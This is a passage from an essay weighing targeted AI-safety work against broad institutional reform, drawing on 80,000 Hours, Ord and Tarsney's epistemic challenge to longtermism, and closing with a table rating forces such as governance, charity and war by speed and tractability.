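or when q is above about 43 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is probably dangerous should therefore choose the targeted project, and a sceptic should choose the reform. The threshold would move a long way if the broad reform did more for AI than the example assumes.

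### The case for targeted work

Targeted work usually needs fewer things to go right. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who thinks people neglect climate change because of a bias towards immediate problems. This person could look for a way to overcome the bias, but would then have to persuade important institutions to use it, and those institutions would have to apply it to climate change. Working on clean energy or carbon policy would be more direct. Similarly, someone worried about untested AI models will usually do more by designing a test than by teaching officials to reason better.

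The best reply is that even work with a short path to impact can be blocked. A researcher may find a reliable test for deception in AI models, but the test will prevent nothing if every company fears that using it would mean losing ground to rivals. 80,000 Hours accepts that improving decisions may be necessary when people can't otherwise put a solution into practice. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is an example.

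Supporters of targeted work also point out that fewer people do it. This is true compared with all of education, diplomacy and public administration, but much less clear compared with the most promising work on institutions. An estimated 100 to 1,000 people do that work, and about 1,000 work on AI alignment and control. The shortage of people is therefore not a good reason to prefer technical research to a well-designed AI law.

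Much of the most useful work is both institutional and targeted. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions corporate governance rules that would both improve decision-making and reduce AI risk by helping companies cooperate on risky technology. Another example is guaranteed access for outside testers, which involves few steps and would help with dangers nobody has thought of yet, because the testers could look for them.

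Which project someone chooses may matter more than which of these forces they work on. Ord told 80,000 Hours that many opportunities can be a hundred times better than others, and that a person's skills matter too. A diplomat who knows Chinese officials working on AI could plausibly do more by arranging a channel for reporting accidents than by retraining as a safety researcher, even if safety research is the better choice for most people.

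### Can anyone predict effects this far ahead?

A more basic objection to all of these comparisons is that the effects of present actions on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. Tarsney examines this worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, where he takes the far future to begin about 1,000 years from now. If the worry is correct, people should decide mainly by effects they can foresee, even if the far future matters enormously.

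Tarsney gives four reasons to take the worry seriously. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly. Their forecasts get worse over longer periods. In complex systems, tiny differences today can produce very large ones later. And it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of an action even centuries ahead.

He then considers attempts to put the world into a better state that lasts. The value of such an attempt depends on how much better the new state is, how much someone can raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would otherwise have lasted. For example, if a country would have adopted an AI testing law two years later anyway, a campaign that brings the law forward gains only those two years, though they could be decisive if advanced AI arrives during them.

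Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But under some plausible assumptions, that case depends on tiny chances of astronomically large benefits, and many people are unwilling to base their choices on those.

The objection is strongest against broad work that people justify by its distant effects. Suppose a civil service reform has a 10 per cent chance each year of being undone. The chance that it is still in place is 73 per cent after three years and about 0.5 per cent after 50. The reform will therefore probably last long enough to improve a decision about AI in 2029, but almost certainly not long enough to improve the values of governments in the next century.

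AI also makes some long-run effects easier to predict. Human extinction would be permanent, so we can know that preventing it would make a lasting difference without forecasting politics in the year 3000. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power could also last a very long time. The case for preventing a catastrophe doesn't depend on the far future, as Shulman and Thornley showed in their cost-benefit argument. But it remains difficult to predict whether a given reform will prevent a catastrophe.

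Tarsney separates the difficulty of predicting what would improve the future from the difficulty of having the power to change it. Tension between America and China is mostly a problem of power, because an ordinary donor may be confident that reducing it would help but have no way to do so. Education is closer to a problem of prediction. A donor can pay for better schools but can't tell what the pupils will do about AI in 30 years.

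### The forces compared

The ratings below are judgements. Speed is how soon a change in each force could alter a decision about AI. Tractability is how much a modest, well-run effort could achieve.

Extra effort would help most in governance, because rules for AI companies directly affect the people making the decisions, and some reforms take only months. War and international tension affect those decisions more, but few people can reduce them, so narrow agreements on reporting accidents or inspecting data centres look more promising than trying to improve relations in general. Charity is most useful when it funds governance work or these agreements. Forecasting and public discussion are cheap to improve, but they achieve little until someone with authority promises to use the results. The case for working on social stability is weakest if AI arrives soon, and the most useful work on terrorism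 is probably preparing a sensible response before an attack.

| Force | Link to real decisions | Direction | Speed | Tractability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Direct for AI rules, loose for general reform | Good if aims are good and power is checked | Months for new offices, years for laws | Moderate | Moderate: clear cases, but few measured effects |
| Forecasting | Weak unless an official will act on the answer | Mostly good, but also helps the badly motivated | Weeks to months | High for accuracy, low for use | Strong on accuracy, weak on decisions |
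| Discourse | Weak unless a government must respond | Mostly good, but open to manipulation | Months for an assembly, years for a law | Moderate | Good on opinions, weak on policy |
| Charity | Direct when it pays for testing and safety research | Mixed, because it also helped AI companies start | Weeks for a grant, about a year for a new organisation | High, if donors choose well | Moderate: clear history, but unclear net effect |
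| Stability | Indirect, through leaders' attention and public trust | Mostly good, but can protect bad rulers | Years to decades | Low | Weak |
| War and tension | Direct, through government pressure on companies | Mostly bad | Tension acts now; war could act within days | Low, except for narrow agreements | Moderate for tension, weak for the effect of a war |
| Terrorism | Mostly indirect, through the political response | Bad, though the response could include good laws | Days to weeks after an attack | Low for preventing attacks, moderate for preparing laws | Weak: mostly one large historical case |
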